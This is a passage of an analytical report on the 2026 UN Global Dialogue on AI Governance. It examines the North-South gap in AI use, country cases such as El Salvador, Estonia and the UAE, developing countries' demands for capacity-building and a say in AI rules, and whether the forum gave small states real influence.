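Brad Smith, Microsoft's vice chair and president, told the Dialogue that 27% of people in the Global North use AI, compared with 15% in the Global South, and that the gap is growing (Richardson, 2026, *The First UN Global AI Dialogue Day 2, Part 2*). Microsoft's report on the first quarter of 2026 gives the exact figures as 27.5% and 15.4%.

Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during a given period. It adjusts anonymised usage data from its own platforms for the market shares of different devices and operating systems, internet penetration, and population. In its report on the second half of 2025, Microsoft (2026) gave figures for both halves of that year. The latest edition, for the second quarter of 2026, came out in September and covers 147 economies, according to MediaPost's *Microsoft Tracks AI Adoption, U.S.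 Stalls* (2026). A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), gives that edition's regional figures.

| Period | Global North | Global South | World | Gap in percentage points | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 15.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 16.3% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 17.8% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
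| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 18.8% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Smith was right that the gap in AI use is growing in percentage points. But use has grown at nearly the same rate in both groups, so the ratio between them has hardly changed. The gap is widening because the South started from a lower level. The South is therefore not catching up, but it is falling further behind only in percentage points. It also has about four-fifths of the world's working-age population, so Microsoft's percentages imply that roughly two-thirds of AI users live there.

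The estimates count someone who tried a chatbot once the same as someone who uses one all day. The change from half-years to quarters makes the 2025 and 2026 figures hard to compare exactly, since fewer people will have used AI at least once in a shorter period. Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns of weak coverage in Russia, Iran and parts of China. Microsoft probably also has less data from countries where most people go online by phone, so its estimates there depend more on the adjustments. Microsoft sells AI, so it has an interest in treating more use as progress.

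The Panel uses "diffusion" to mean the spread of AI through firms and sectors after they have changed how they work. Microsoft's reports also have the word in their title, which can confuse the Panel's readers, but they count individuals who have opened a website or an app, which is much closer to measuring access.

Much of the usage gap may be the old digital divide. Microsoft's AI Economy Institute attributes the gap to unequal access to the internet, basic digital skills and electricity, according to The Star's *AI use surges globally but rich-poor divide widens, Microsoft says* (2026).

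### El Salvador, Estonia and the United Arab Emirates

El Salvador's vice-president, Félix Ulloa, told the session on divides that every pupil in the country's public schools now has a personal AI tutor. According to the government, Elon Musk's company xAI provides the tutors free under an agreement with President Nayib Bukele. The government says it has handed out more than 1.2 million laptops and tablets, and that pupils and teachers use Google Classroom every day to manage lessons. It says pupils in mountain villages without an internet connection had used the laptops to play solitaire before it turned to Starlink, Musk's satellite internet service.

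If Ulloa's account is accurate, El Salvador has largely solved the problem of access for its pupils. Adoption in Opp's sense is less certain, because Ulloa reported the number of devices and 1.6 million consultations through a state telemedicine service, but no results on what pupils have learned. Given the Turkish trial, a government that provides every child with an AI tutor would want to know whether the tutor gives hints or answers.

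El Salvador's AI capacity is mixed. It has a national AI agency and four laws on AI, data protection, cybersecurity and robotics. A UNESCO assessment of its readiness for AI, published in June 2026, rated its legislation well but noted the gap between urban and rural areas. One businessman's companies supply both the tutor and many pupils' connection to it, and the tutor is free only as long as xAI agrees. This gives the country little bargaining power if it wants to change how the tutor behaves.

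Estonia depends on foreign companies too. The United Nations transcript *AI opportunities and implications* quotes President Alar Karis as saying that his country is too small to build its own platform. It worked with OpenAI and Google, which made a version for Estonian schools that discusses a question with pupils instead of simply answering it. Estonia offered courses to every teacher before starting the programme in the upper secondary years, and it is now extending the programme to primary schools. Teachers must know how AI works but don't have to use it.

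So Estonia, a rich European country that co-chaired the Dialogue, is behind in building AI but ahead in most other aspects of the divide. It decided what it wanted from the product and prepared its teachers first. Karis gave no learning results either, and claimed only that all teachers and students in the programme are now familiar with what AI can do. Estonia also depends on its suppliers remaining willing to serve it, though having two makes it less exposed than a country with one.

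The United Arab Emirates (UAE) leads the world in AI use, at 70.1% in the first quarter of 2026, according to a Microsoft estimate rather than a national statistic. For the second quarter, the 凤凰网 report repeats 70.1%, while the Thai news site RYT9 (2026) gives 73.3%, so "over 70%" is the safest wording. The UAE belongs to the G77, which shows how varied the Global South is.

The UAE can build models as well as use them, and the Panel lists its Falcon family among the world's open-weight models. But the UAE lacks control over its supply of chips, a problem of compute concentration that more training or adoption would not solve. Its 70% usage rate also does not measure whether Emirati institutions can tell when an AI system is failing the people who use it.

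These cases suggest that a good test of which side of the AI divide a country is on is whether it can find out that an AI system is serving its people badly, and then fix, restrict or replace it. By that standard, Estonia seems to be in a stronger position than El Salvador, even though neither has built the AI its schools use. The ability to build a frontier model is a worse test because almost every country would fail it, and the AI divide would then mean the same thing as concentration. Use alone is too easy a test, since all three countries would pass.

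### How one gap can narrow while another widens

If free chatbots raised use in the Global South to the Northern level within a few years, the gap in Microsoft's table would disappear. But the capacity gap would widen if ministries meanwhile bought all their AI from abroad, dropped their own projects and hired nobody to test what they bought. The Panel describes a mild version of this, writing that countries relying on foreign models and cloud services may gain access while "losing practical control" over standards, safeguards and local fit.

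Governments would need to measure access, adoption and capacity separately to detect this. For access, they could track prices, connections and the languages in which a tool works acceptably. For adoption, they could count the clinics, schools and firms that have built AI into their work, and check whether results improved. For capacity, they could measure how many public bodies can test a system before buying it, how many contracts let them change supplier and keep their data, and how a model's error rates in the local language and English compare.

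Such measures are rare. The Panel complains that the standard frameworks count inputs such as investments, training programmes and institutions. UNESCO's director-general, for example, told the session on divides that its training and tools had reached more than 50,000 civil servants and judicial staff in 192 countries. That averages about 260 people per country, and the number alone doesn't show whether any of those governments can now audit an AI system.

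Capacity can also grow while measured use falls. A regional centre that tested medical chatbots in Tigrinya, Amharic and Somali would add to the capacity of several countries. If it found the chatbots unsafe and health ministries withdrew them, Microsoft's usage figures for those countries might fall.

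## Senegal and the developing countries' case for inclusive cooperation

Samba Diouf, Senegal's telecommunications and digital economy minister, co-chaired the Geneva session on AI divides with Jovan Kurbalija, executive director of the Diplo Foundation, which trains diplomats in digital policy. Diouf argued there that every country should be able to build its own AI capability. The government had appointed him five weeks earlier, on 1 June, in a reshuffle that split his portfolio from communications (Njoya, 2026, *Senegal Appoints Samba Diouf as Telecommunications and Digital Economy Minister*). The hosts in Geneva still used the old combined title, while a CIA list of foreign governments calls him Minister of Telecommunications and Digital Affairs.

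According to the United Nations transcript of the session, Diouf wanted every country, especially developing ones, to be able to build its own capability and adapt AI to its national priorities. He tied this to Senegal's New Deal Technologique, a government programme that covers digital skills, AI, infrastructure, public platforms and innovation. Njoya puts its cost at 1.1 trillion CFA francs, or $1.95 billion, for 2025 to 2034. The acting head of UNCTAD told the same session that the world would spend close to $800 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, which on average is more per day than Senegal's programme costs over ten years. Senegal's budget is enough to train people and put public services online, but too small to develop frontier models.

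Diouf seemed to accept this. In his closing remarks, he said that countries understand digital sovereignty differently. For Senegal, he said, it means raising skills, because the country lacks the technology but has people who can master it. He added that AI is booming in countries with large populations and heavy investment, and that Senegal has neither. He concluded that small countries should build AI together and called for a regional strategy on data governance.

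In his report to the full meeting the next day, he raised even more basic problems. According to the United Nations' transcript of that session, *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, he said that West Africa is still working on connectivity, infrastructure and devices, and has to fix those before it can go further with AI.

Diouf also spoke in Senegal's slot among the governments that day, but on behalf of the Global Network for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building, the group of training and research centres that Guterres had promoted in his opening speech. Diouf said that Kenya and Saudi Arabia started the network and that its centres are in countries as different as Niger, Germany and China. He asked governments, universities, charities and companies to contribute expertise and resources. He did not set out a national position, so Senegal's own views have to be drawn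 from his remarks as co-chair, which were short and partly improvised.

### The shared argument

Diouf's remarks fit an argument that developing countries made throughout the two days. No delegation set it out step by step, but it amounts to this:

1. A few companies and countries hold most of the world's AI capability.
2. A country without capability of its own cannot shape the AI it uses, or govern it properly.
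3. Markets will not close the gap by themselves.
4. Governments should therefore build capacity in developing countries together, through the UN, and give every country a say in the rules.

The G77 and China came closest to making the whole argument. Uruguay's deputy ambassador, Gabriela González, read the group's statement at the opening plenary, according to the United Nations transcript. She said that AI was above all a development issue for the group, and that its benefits would not arrive automatically. The group expects the next divide to be less about access to technology than about the capacity to shape it, govern it and adapt it to national circumstances.

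Zambia spoke for the Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity Building, which it launched with China. The South Centre, an intergovernmental think tank for developing countries, addressed many of the same issues in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). Lesotho and Uganda also endorsed a statement by the African Group, the bloc of African states at the UN.

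These groups usually asked for capacity and a say in governing AI together, but the two demands have different grounds. The case for capacity depends on what markets will do and what a country needs in order to govern AI, while the case for a say is mostly about legitimacy. The South Centre argued that a handful of large economies cannot decide how to govern AI, and that talks on the subject are legitimate only if the Global South has an equal voice. If that is right, it would still be right if every country could build its own models, so showing that falling prices will solve the capacity problem does not answer the demand for a say.

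### Depending on other countries' AI

The evidence for concentration is good, and the G77 and China could cite the Scientific Panel for it. Chad's telecommunications minister went further, saying that AI development rests in the hands of very few and that this violates human dignity and the ethical commitments on AI that countries adopted at UNESCO in 2021. He did not explain how unequal ownership by itself violates anyone's dignity, and the case for inclusive cooperation doesn't depend on so strong a claim.

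The case for inclusive cooperation needs to explain why concentrated compute is bad for the countries that lack it. Most countries import their aircraft and many of their medicines from a few producers, and are better off for it. Urvashi Aneja, founder of the research organisation Digital Futures Lab, made a similar point in the session on divides. She called dependency inevitable and said it exists in every sector. In her view, the important question is whether a country has the power to manage its dependency on its own terms.

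AI differs from aircraft in two ways that make this harder. The supplier of a proprietary model can change or withdraw it remotely, whereas an airline that falls out with the manufacturer still has its aeroplanes. Models also carry assumptions from their training data, which matters when they are used in schools or courts. Mali's minister said that AI reflects the biases of the people who train it, and Eswatini's prime minister objected to small states becoming mere consumers of systems trained on "realities unlike their own".

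Governments disagreed about how much independence to seek. Algeria's minister, Sid Ali Zerrouki, wanted "sovereign" capacity and said only two countries were building or shaping AI while all the others followed. That is an exaggeration, since companies in South Korea, France and the United Arab Emirates also build models. Brazil's ambassador for technology, Eugênio Vargas Garcia, agreed that perhaps two countries could master every layer of the technology, but he described digital sovereignty more modestly, as gradually reducing dependencies. A government would concentrate on the most critical infrastructure, spread its purchases among several suppliers, and develop its own products in niches where it has an advantage.

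Brazil's version is more useful for most countries. Senegal could add a second cloud supplier, or write a contract that lets a ministry move its data elsewhere, without waiting for a national AI industry. Even the United States cannot be fully independent, because it relies on Taiwan for chips.

### Governing AI without building it

Zerrouki made the clearest case that countries without capability cannot govern AI. He told the session on divides that a country lacking connectivity, trusted data, cybersecurity, skills, cloud services, research and computing power will have to govern a technology it cannot fully shape. He called this dependency, not inclusion. Ireland's minister, from a richer country, conceded part of the point, saying that states with less developed AI infrastructure often have less influence over the rules, even when AI greatly affects their people.

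But small states already regulate AI without much compute. El Salvador has its four laws and an agency. Moldova was among the first to sign the Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights, and is now aligning its law with the European Union's AI Act. Indonesia's minister, Meutya Hafid, reported that online platforms had deactivated 5 million accounts in about five months under a regulation that keeps children under 16 off high-risk services. This shows that a government can make foreign technology companies act without building the technology itself, although the regulation covers children's accounts rather than AI models, and Indonesia has more than 280 million people whom the platforms want as customers.

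Developing countries can also take part in AI cooperation by helping to write technical standards. Gilles Thonet of the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), a standards body, told the session that a country does not need a large AI industry to do this, because members decide by consensus. He said more than a third of the countries on the AI committee that the IEC runs with its sister body ISO have developing economies. That share is encouraging, but it doesn't show who drafts the standards or who can afford to send engineers to every meeting.

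The best reply to these examples is that passing a law is much easier than enforcing it. Peru's delegate said that many countries already share the values in international AI principles but cannot put them into practice. Linda Bonyo, whose organisation Lawyers Hub publishes an index of AI governance in Africa, told the closing plenary that African states sign treaties and then fail to write them into national law. Aneja called this kind of problem the "oversight gap". She said that governments and donors in the Global South routinely underinvest in evaluating AI systems, setting standards for buying them, recording incidents and monitoring the systems after purchase.

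So the second step of the argument holds for capacity but is much weaker for compute. A regulator that wants to know whether a loan-scoring system discriminates needs competent staff, good test data and access to the system. It can rent the computing power. It may also need to force a foreign company to grant access, which is harder for a country with a small market, and more chips would not change that. The Group of Friends addressed this by saying that AI developers and suppliers should obey the laws of the countries where people use their products.

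Hafid summed up Indonesia's position as "capacity before compliance". She wanted access to cloud and computing resources, technology partnerships, AI in local languages and voluntary finance. She also rejected a single set of rules for countries at different levels of development. Malawi's minister described the problem this position addresses. He said Malawi lacks scale, yet others expect it to meet the same high standards, so it must either take unacceptable risks or fall behind.

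The slogan is risky if taken literally, because building capacity has no clear end point and a government could postpone safeguards indefinitely. Eswatini's prime minister emphasized safeguards instead, calling voluntary principles insufficient and asking for rules that governments can enforce at home and across borders, with audits and remedies. Aneja argued that safety should not come second, because unsafe systems harm people, who then lose trust in AI, and this slows the adoption that governments want.

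Indonesia's own regulation on children may offer a way to reconcile these positions, because its most expensive duties fall on large platforms, which can comply immediately. "Capacity before compliance" makes good sense for reporting duties that would overwhelm a ministry with three technical staff, but it is a weak reason to exempt a multinational company from testing its product.

### What markets supply

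Markets do spread the use of AI, in the Global South as well as the North. Open-weight models have cut the cost of entry, and many chatbots are free. In Geneva, the United States' representative presented a similar approach as policy, saying her government hopes to spread American AI, from chips to applications, among partner countries. She described widespread adoption as the way to realise AI's benefits.

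Pedro Manuel Moreno, the acting head of UNCTAD, explained why capability does not spread in the same way. A data centre needs reliable power, water for cooling, fast connections, skilled staff and predictable rules on data, all in the same place at the same time. If one is missing, the investment goes elsewhere. A government that fixes four of the five may therefore see no more investment than one that fixes none. This is a good reason to expect private money to stay where it already is, even as the total grows.

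Small languages face a similar problem. A speaker from the UN Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues said developers assume they can build AI for large groups and then scale it down. He argued that this fails for small communities because their data and ways of using technology are different. Building for them takes separate research, which a company has little reason to fund for a few thousand customers.

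Skilled people also move to where the money is. Vukosi Marivate, a Panel member who directs an AI institute at the University of Pretoria, said Africa should plan for some of its researchers to leave and find ways for them to contribute from abroad. He also wanted African companies to invest 0.5 or 1 per cent of their after-tax profits in research and development. This was one of the few proposals in the session that put a demand on private companies in the South.

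Open models are the strongest evidence on the other side, and Lesotho's deputy prime minister praised open software, data and models for cutting both costs and dependency. Egypt's representative was more cautious, saying that an open model without local infrastructure or skills moves the barrier "from cost to capability". Egypt has experience with this, having released an Arabic language model called Karnak, which it uses in a legal assistant, a language tutor and healthcare tools. Civil society groups also pointed out that even open-source models often depend on closed infrastructure for hosting and distribution, according to *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance* (Lean, 2026).

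Brad Smith of Microsoft nevertheless overstated how badly the market is doing. He told the closing plenary that, on current trends, the North's rate of AI use would be more than double the South's within a year. But in Microsoft's own figures, the Northern rate has stayed at about 1.8 times the Southern one since early 2025.

The claim that markets will not close the gap is therefore too broad. Markets are bringing chatbots to people who have a phone and a connection. They are much less likely to provide a national testing laboratory, a medical data set in a minor language or a power line to a poor district, because the people who would benefit cannot pay enough. There is a solid economic case for spending public money on these, but a weaker one for subsidising ordinary chatbot use.

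### What they asked the UN to do

The demands overlapped, but they were not the same.

| Who asked | What they asked for |
|---|---|
| G77 and China | Permanent capacity-building for universities, regulators and public administrations; technology transfer; voluntary finance; better coordination within the UN |
| Group of Friends | An equal right for all countries to develop AI; help with data centres and networks; shared safety-testing data; an end to unilateral economic measures |
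| South Centre | National control over training data; compulsory technology transfer with technical help; a substantive part in setting standards |
| Bangladesh | Access to compute on easy terms for the least developed countries; small open models trained on Southern data; local innovation hubs |
| Pakistan | Shared ownership of models, data sets, benchmarks and safety rules |
| Mali | International rules that protect countries' rights over their data; AI that represents African languages and cultures |
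| Lesotho | A common framework for making scattered public records usable by AI |

The proposals differ most over what should be compulsory. The South Centre said that governments should mandate knowledge sharing and technology transfer. It did not say who would have to transfer what, and private companies own most of the technology. Brazil's ambassador expected countries to negotiate transfers case by case, with benefits for both sides. The G77 and China, the largest group of developing countries, asked only for voluntary finance, which is less than its language about inequality might suggest. That request was in line with the wording that all UN members had accepted in the Global Digital Compact.

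The Group of Friends objected to unilateral economic measures, a standard UN phrase for sanctions and similar restrictions. In a debate about AI, the obvious target is American export controls on chips, although Zambia's ambassador did not name them. Lifting the controls would mainly help buyers who can already afford large numbers of advanced chips, above all in China. Malawi would gain little, since the first obstacles its minister listed were low foreign investment and unreliable electricity.

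Other delegates were impatient with general calls for cooperation. Botswana's minister complained that developing countries were repeatedly told to find partners, when they needed something specific, such as a global fund. Nepal's ambassador also backed the proposed fund, then asked for the right way to close the gap, which Kurbalija called a difficult question. Zerrouki proposed judging international cooperation by whether countries leave the process with stronger institutions and skills, not by the number of declarations. The South Centre similarly wanted results that countries could measure, finance and audit.

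By that test, the UN's record is hard to assess. UNESCO's Mariya Gabriel told the second day's plenary that a survey had found 623 AI capacity-building initiatives across 66 UN bodies. Only 87, about one in seven, involved more than one body. Most of the work was on tools and research, with comparatively little training or reporting of results. The G77 and China were right to ask for better coordination, but these numbers also suggest that adding more UN programmes would be a poor way to achieve it.

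Rich countries can also support capacity without the UN. Britain's minister said its AI for Development programme was helping to build tools in more than 40 African languages and supporting 13 AI laboratories and a maternal health service in Kenya that has reached millions of mothers. Japan and Australia described their own programmes in Asia, the Pacific and Africa. The main argument for going through the UN is that recipients help decide the partners and priorities, which a donor would otherwise choose itself. That matters most to countries that no donor is especially keen to work with. For Kenya, which many donors want to work with, bilateral help may well be faster.

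### Electricity, data and policy at home

Much of what holds developing countries back has little to do with American or Chinese companies. Diouf listed gaps in connectivity, electricity, devices and knowledge. Lesotho's deputy prime minister, Nthomeng Majara, told the opening plenary that many African countries have plenty of data, but that it is not organised or ready for responsible use in AI. The Maldives' minister said that AI cannot compensate for weak data systems or institutions.

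Some of these are policy problems that only the governments concerned can solve. Rwanda's minister said African countries should look inwards for solutions, because an entrepreneur cannot easily grow across borders when every market has different rules. Forty-nine African countries adopted a joint declaration on AI in Kigali in 2025, and she said work to harmonise their regulations had begun. African governments can do this without permission from the countries that own the chips, and it is close to the regional strategy that Diouf wanted.

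Training can also fail for domestic reasons. A speaker from Smart City, an organisation that has trained over 400,000 people in the Philippines, said that local governments have no budget to hire or deploy the people who become AI-literate. Egypt's representative wanted the Dialogue to judge each capacity-building proposal by whether it leads to real participation. Egypt linked its digital skills course to a platform for freelance work and to a tax law for freelancers, so that graduates could earn a legal income from their new skills. The representative gave no figures on how many graduates earn such an income.

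The developing countries' best answer is that poverty causes many of these domestic problems. Building an electricity grid costs a government much more than passing a data protection law. Malawi's minister said that the country's ambition exceeds its resources and asked for investment in energy, computing power and skills together. Mali's minister and the head of Libya's Presidential Council both described insecurity as an obstacle, which a digital ministry can do little about. If investors need every condition at once, as Moreno said about data centres, a poor country could carry out sensible reforms for years before seeing any private investment. Outside help could fill the gap in the meantime.

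The case for international support therefore still holds, but the objection should change what the support pays for. Accelerators are of little use to a university whose power fails every afternoon. In many of the poorest countries, electricity and internet access would come first, and they would also benefit people who never use AI. Development banks already finance both, so a new AI fund would probably do more good by paying for work those banks tend to neglect, such as organizing public records and testing AI systems before ministries buy them.

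### The charge of neocolonialism

Some civil society groups thought the governments' case did not go far enough. Before the Dialogue, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, two networks of groups from developing countries, issued a joint statement on what they called "AI extractivism". Lean quotes their charge that AI innovation "has consolidated the neocolonial structures of development". They mean that the South supplies minerals, land, energy, water and badly paid labour for training models, while others control the technology and take most of the benefit.

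Several governments made a milder version of the complaint. The head of Libya's Presidential Council compared data to natural resources and said Africa should not let others exploit it unless Africa also benefits. The South Centre warned that developing countries could come to depend on foreign AI trained on their own national data.

The comparison with colonial trade is reasonable for labour and minerals, where poorer countries export the inputs and buy back the finished product on terms set elsewhere. It works less well for energy and water, because nearly three-quarters of the world's AI compute is in the United States, so most of the electricity and cooling water for it must come from there too. Colonial powers also took resources by force, whereas many governments today compete to attract data centres. Oman told the session on divides that it was planning hubs of several gigawatts, and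 Kazakhstan told the plenary that it wanted at least one gigawatt. A government's consent does not necessarily make a data centre fair to a village that loses its water supply, but it does make "neocolonial" a disputable description of the whole system.

The two networks proposed borrowing the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities" from climate diplomacy. Under it, all countries share a duty, but richer ones do more because they have more means and did more to cause the problem. Chad's minister similarly called for cooperation that takes account of what each country can afford. The principle only partly suits AI. Rich countries clearly have more means, but it is harder to show that their AI industries caused the poor infrastructure that leaves other countries behind. The networks blame the unequal world economy more generally.

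They also wanted a binding UN treaty on human rights abuses by companies, a shared public computing facility for researchers in the South, and a worldwide moratorium on selling or using high-risk systems such as remote biometric recognition, social scoring, spyware and autonomous weapons. The Dialogue could not have agreed to a moratorium on autonomous weapons, because its mandate excludes military AI.

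The networks and the governments want different things on data. The South Centre would treat training data as a sovereign resource, and Mali claimed a sovereign right to collect, store and analyse it. The networks want communities to have rights over their own data, with safeguards for collective privacy, and the speaker from the Permanent Forum made the same demand for indigenous peoples. Under national sovereignty, a ministry that holds recordings of a minority language could decide who uses them, and the people who speak the language might have no more say than they had when a foreign company took the data. The moratorium would restrict governments in the South as well as companies in the North, and neither the G77 and China nor the Group of Friends called for one in their plenary speeches.

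## Whether a seat in the room gives influence

Developing countries asked in Geneva for a say in governing AI, and the UN answered that the Dialogue gives them one. In ITU's press release on the opening day, Guterres said that every country had a seat at the table for the first time. IT-Online, a South African technology news site, carried a stronger claim that developing countries take part "with full standing to shape outcomes".

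Participation can mean getting into a meeting, being heard there, helping to set the agenda, or affecting the outcome. A small country can easily attend and be heard without influencing the agenda or the outcome. The United Nations' *FAQ* on the Dialogue sets a demanding standard by defining inclusion as a genuine chance to contribute and to see those contributions reflected in the outcomes. The Geneva Dialogue did well at letting countries in but much less well at giving them influence over the result.

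### What the UN Foundation asked for

The United Nations Foundation is a private charity that supports the UN's work. On 5 February 2026, it brought together ambassadors, UN officials, experts, companies and civil society groups in New York to discuss what would make the Dialogue and the Scientific Panel succeed. Diplomats from Kenya, South Korea and Britain co-hosted the meeting. The Foundation's unsigned summary of the discussion, *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026), mostly reports participants' views, which are not necessarily the Foundation's own.

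Participants called geographic balance essential and emphasized the Global South. They wanted the Dialogue to publish clear timelines, include non-governmental groups from the start, and let officials take part remotely from their capitals. They also wanted more training for diplomats. A country can hardly influence a debate if its representative can't follow it. Participants did not expect final answers from a first session, but they thought its credibility would depend on concrete results, even small ones.

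Participants worried that AI would deepen inequality if compute, data and skills stayed concentrated. Only about 2% of AI research comes from Africa, according to the summary. They also warned that complex rules could shut out small companies and that systems trained in rich countries can work badly elsewhere. They thought the biggest future divide would be between countries able to shape AI and countries that only consume what others make.

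Devex's *Mind the AI gap* reports that Claire Melamed, the Foundation's vice president for AI and digital cooperation, spoke at the India AI Impact Summit the same month. She said that over 100 countries have no place in forums such as the G7 and G20 where governments discuss AI, and argued that the UN must therefore lead because it is the only platform open to all of them.

Melamed's argument is mainly about getting a seat in the room, while the participants in New York also asked for results. Both set out their expectations before the Dialogue, which are a reasonable standard for judging it.

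### Who came

Good evidence supports Melamed's point about exclusion. *Governing AI for Humanity*, a 2024 report by a UN advisory body, examined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN. Seven countries belonged to all of the initiatives, while 118 countries, most of them in the Global South, belonged to none.

Delegations from 163 countries came to Geneva, including six heads of state or government and more than 60 ministers. The UN has 193 members, so about 30 did not attend. Even if all of those were among the 118 countries that had no part in any of the seven initiatives, nearly 90 of the 118 sent someone to the Dialogue. Attending a two-day meeting is a much lighter commitment than joining an agreement, but the Dialogue was a large improvement in how many countries were admitted.

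Published attendance figures vary. The UN reports over 3,000 people, and CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* repeats that figure along with the 163 delegations. The Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung (2026), a German political foundation, reports around 4,000 people from more than 170 countries. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!, gives more than 4,200 from nearly 170 states. It cites the UN's FAQ page, which now has the lower figures, so the UN has apparently revised its numbers. The higher figures probably count registrations and the lower ones people who attended, so the lower ones are safer to quote.

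These totals don't show how many participants came from developing countries or how large each country's delegation was. The 3,000 people represented 163 governments and more than 1,000 organisations, an average of fewer than three each. The UN says it designed the programme to support smaller delegations. But the thematic discussions ran two at a time, and the organisers added 59 side events, so a team of two or three must have missed most of what was going on.

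Cost kept some people away. The UN relied on voluntary contributions to help selected participants from developing countries attend, and it lists four contributors: the ASEAN Foundation, two German political foundations and the Slovak foreign ministry. No other government and no AI company is on the list. The FAQ does not give the number of people who received help. Four is few donors for a forum whose legitimacy depends on universal participation.

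The Global Network Initiative, a coalition of technology companies, civil society groups, investors and academics, published several reactions to the Dialogue. One of them, *Participation Doesn’t End When the Room Closes*, calls for help for organisations with fewer resources and for channels for people who cannot travel. Governments made a similar request in New York in February, when they asked for formats that officials could join from their capitals. Remote participation costs much less than flights and hotels in Geneva, but remote delegates miss the informal conversations outside the sessions.

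### Who got a hearing

Governments signed up to speak through the UN's online portal for delegates, while other participants used a separate form, according to a letter from the co-chairs, López and Tammsaar (2026). Monday's plenary did not have time for all the speakers, so the co-chairs continued down the list on Tuesday afternoon. The United Nations transcript shows that Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, spoke first that afternoon, so evidently poor countries were not the only ones placed late on the list.

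The programme set aside 90 minutes for this second round, enough for 30 countries if each spoke for three minutes with no pauses in between. A minister can state a position in three minutes but can't do much to answer anyone else's. In New York in February, the co-chairs had stressed the need for new formats and wanted to avoid plenaries made up only of speeches, but the government segments in Geneva were largely speeches.

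The thematic discussions gave delegates more chance to respond to each other. A government representative and a non-governmental participant co-chaired each one, as Diouf and Kurbalija did for the session on divides, and others could sign up to speak. Nepal's ambassador, for example, asked a question during one and got a reply.

Speaking through a group is a partial solution for small states. The G77 and China delivered its statement at the opening plenary, so its members' shared position was heard on the first day whether or not their own ministers got to speak. But a group statement has to leave out whatever its members disagree about. EJIL: Talk! points out that the G77 and China's statement contains no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom. Uruguay's deputy ambassador read out that statement, yet Uruguay's own statement refers to AI "grounded in international human rights law",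 so the group's text is an incomplete guide to views in the Global South.

Civil society groups were also heard, and not only at side events. Raman Jit Singh Chima of the Association for Progressive Communications, an international network that works on digital rights, gave a keynote in the "Dialogue of Dialogues" session on the second afternoon (published as *APC's keynote address at the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026*). Even so, the Global Network Initiative's contributor found that the richest exchanges often took place at side events, where smaller groups looked closely at projects from different regions. Such events are good for learning from one another but less so for influencing governments, whose delegates may well have been in the main hall.

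### Who set the agenda

Developing countries probably had their greatest formal power over the agenda in 2025, before the Dialogue existed. The General Assembly adopted the seven permitted topics by consensus, so in principle Malawi could have held up the resolution as easily as the United States could. Even so, compute concentration was not one of the topics.

Within those limits, the co-chairs consulted widely on the programme. Organisations and individuals sent 1,532 written submissions. In *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), Urvashi Aneja, who had spoken in the session on divides, and Aarushi Gupta, her colleague at Digital Futures Lab, report that more than half came from Asia and Africa and that civil society sent more than any other group. They call the regional share striking, and it is unusual for a debate about AI rules. But it does not show that the poorest countries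 were well represented, because roughly three-quarters of the world's people live on those two continents, and Asia includes China, Japan and South Korea.

Governments were slower to join in. By February, just over 40 of them, about a fifth of the UN's members, had taken part in the early consultations, according to the United Nations Foundation. More presumably joined later, but the early stages are when organisers can still change the plan for a meeting.

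ITU reported that only governments ranked capacity-building first, while most other groups chose safety. The organisers gave all four themes, including these two, three hours each, so neither ranking appears to have changed the programme. More than 500 submissions also asked for the Dialogue to continue beyond its first session, according to the trade publication People Matters, but that decision belonged to the Assembly rather than the co-chairs.

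The UN has published the submissions and says they informed the agenda, but a group in Lilongwe still can't tell from this what happened to its own. At an event described in the Global Network Initiative's *Reflections on the Inaugural UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, participants asked for more transparency about how the organisers shape the agenda and its inputs. A short published explanation of which proposals the co-chairs accepted or rejected, and why, would take little work. Without one, contributors can't tell whether the consultation changed the programme.

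The choice of co-chairs may help small countries more than any number of submissions. On 16 October 2026, the President of the General Assembly appointed the co-chairs for the New York session: Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of South Korea, who had co-hosted the Foundation's meeting in February. Williams, the ambassador of a country of about 50,000 people, will help decide how the second session works and what goes into the summary. A country that small would be very unlikely to get such a role in the G20.

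### Who affected the outcome

The main written result of the Geneva Dialogue is the 18-page Co-Chairs' Summary, published on 8 September, according to *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) from the Center on International Cooperation, a research institute at New York University. Governments did not negotiate the summary. The UN calls this a deliberate choice that lets every country take part on an equal footing, without the constraints of formal negotiation.

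This is partly true. Negotiations favour countries with large legal teams and enough staff to argue over wording through the night, and a single powerful state can block a text that everyone else supports. But where states decide by consensus, a small country can also refuse to agree until others take its concerns into account. No delegation had that leverage in Geneva. A minister could only make a good case and hope that López and Tammsaar would include it, which is a weaker position than the phrase "full standing to shape outcomes" suggests.

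The summary nevertheless reflects developing countries' positions fairly well. It stresses building capacity as well as providing access, which is close to what the G77 and China said at the opening plenary, and it lists computing power among the persistent divides. This suggests influence but does not prove it, since the Panel had made a similar argument and other participants might have produced the same wording.

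Civil society groups seem to have had less success with their most ambitious demands. CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* describes their request that the summary include "red lines", such as bans on biometric mass surveillance, social scoring and manipulative AI design. The UN lists four areas of emerging convergence from the summary. One covers human rights and the protection of children, but none contains a ban. Nobody had to approve the summary, but the co-chairs set out to describe agreement among governments, so they couldn't easily include a ban that some governments would oppose, even if it had strong support outside government.

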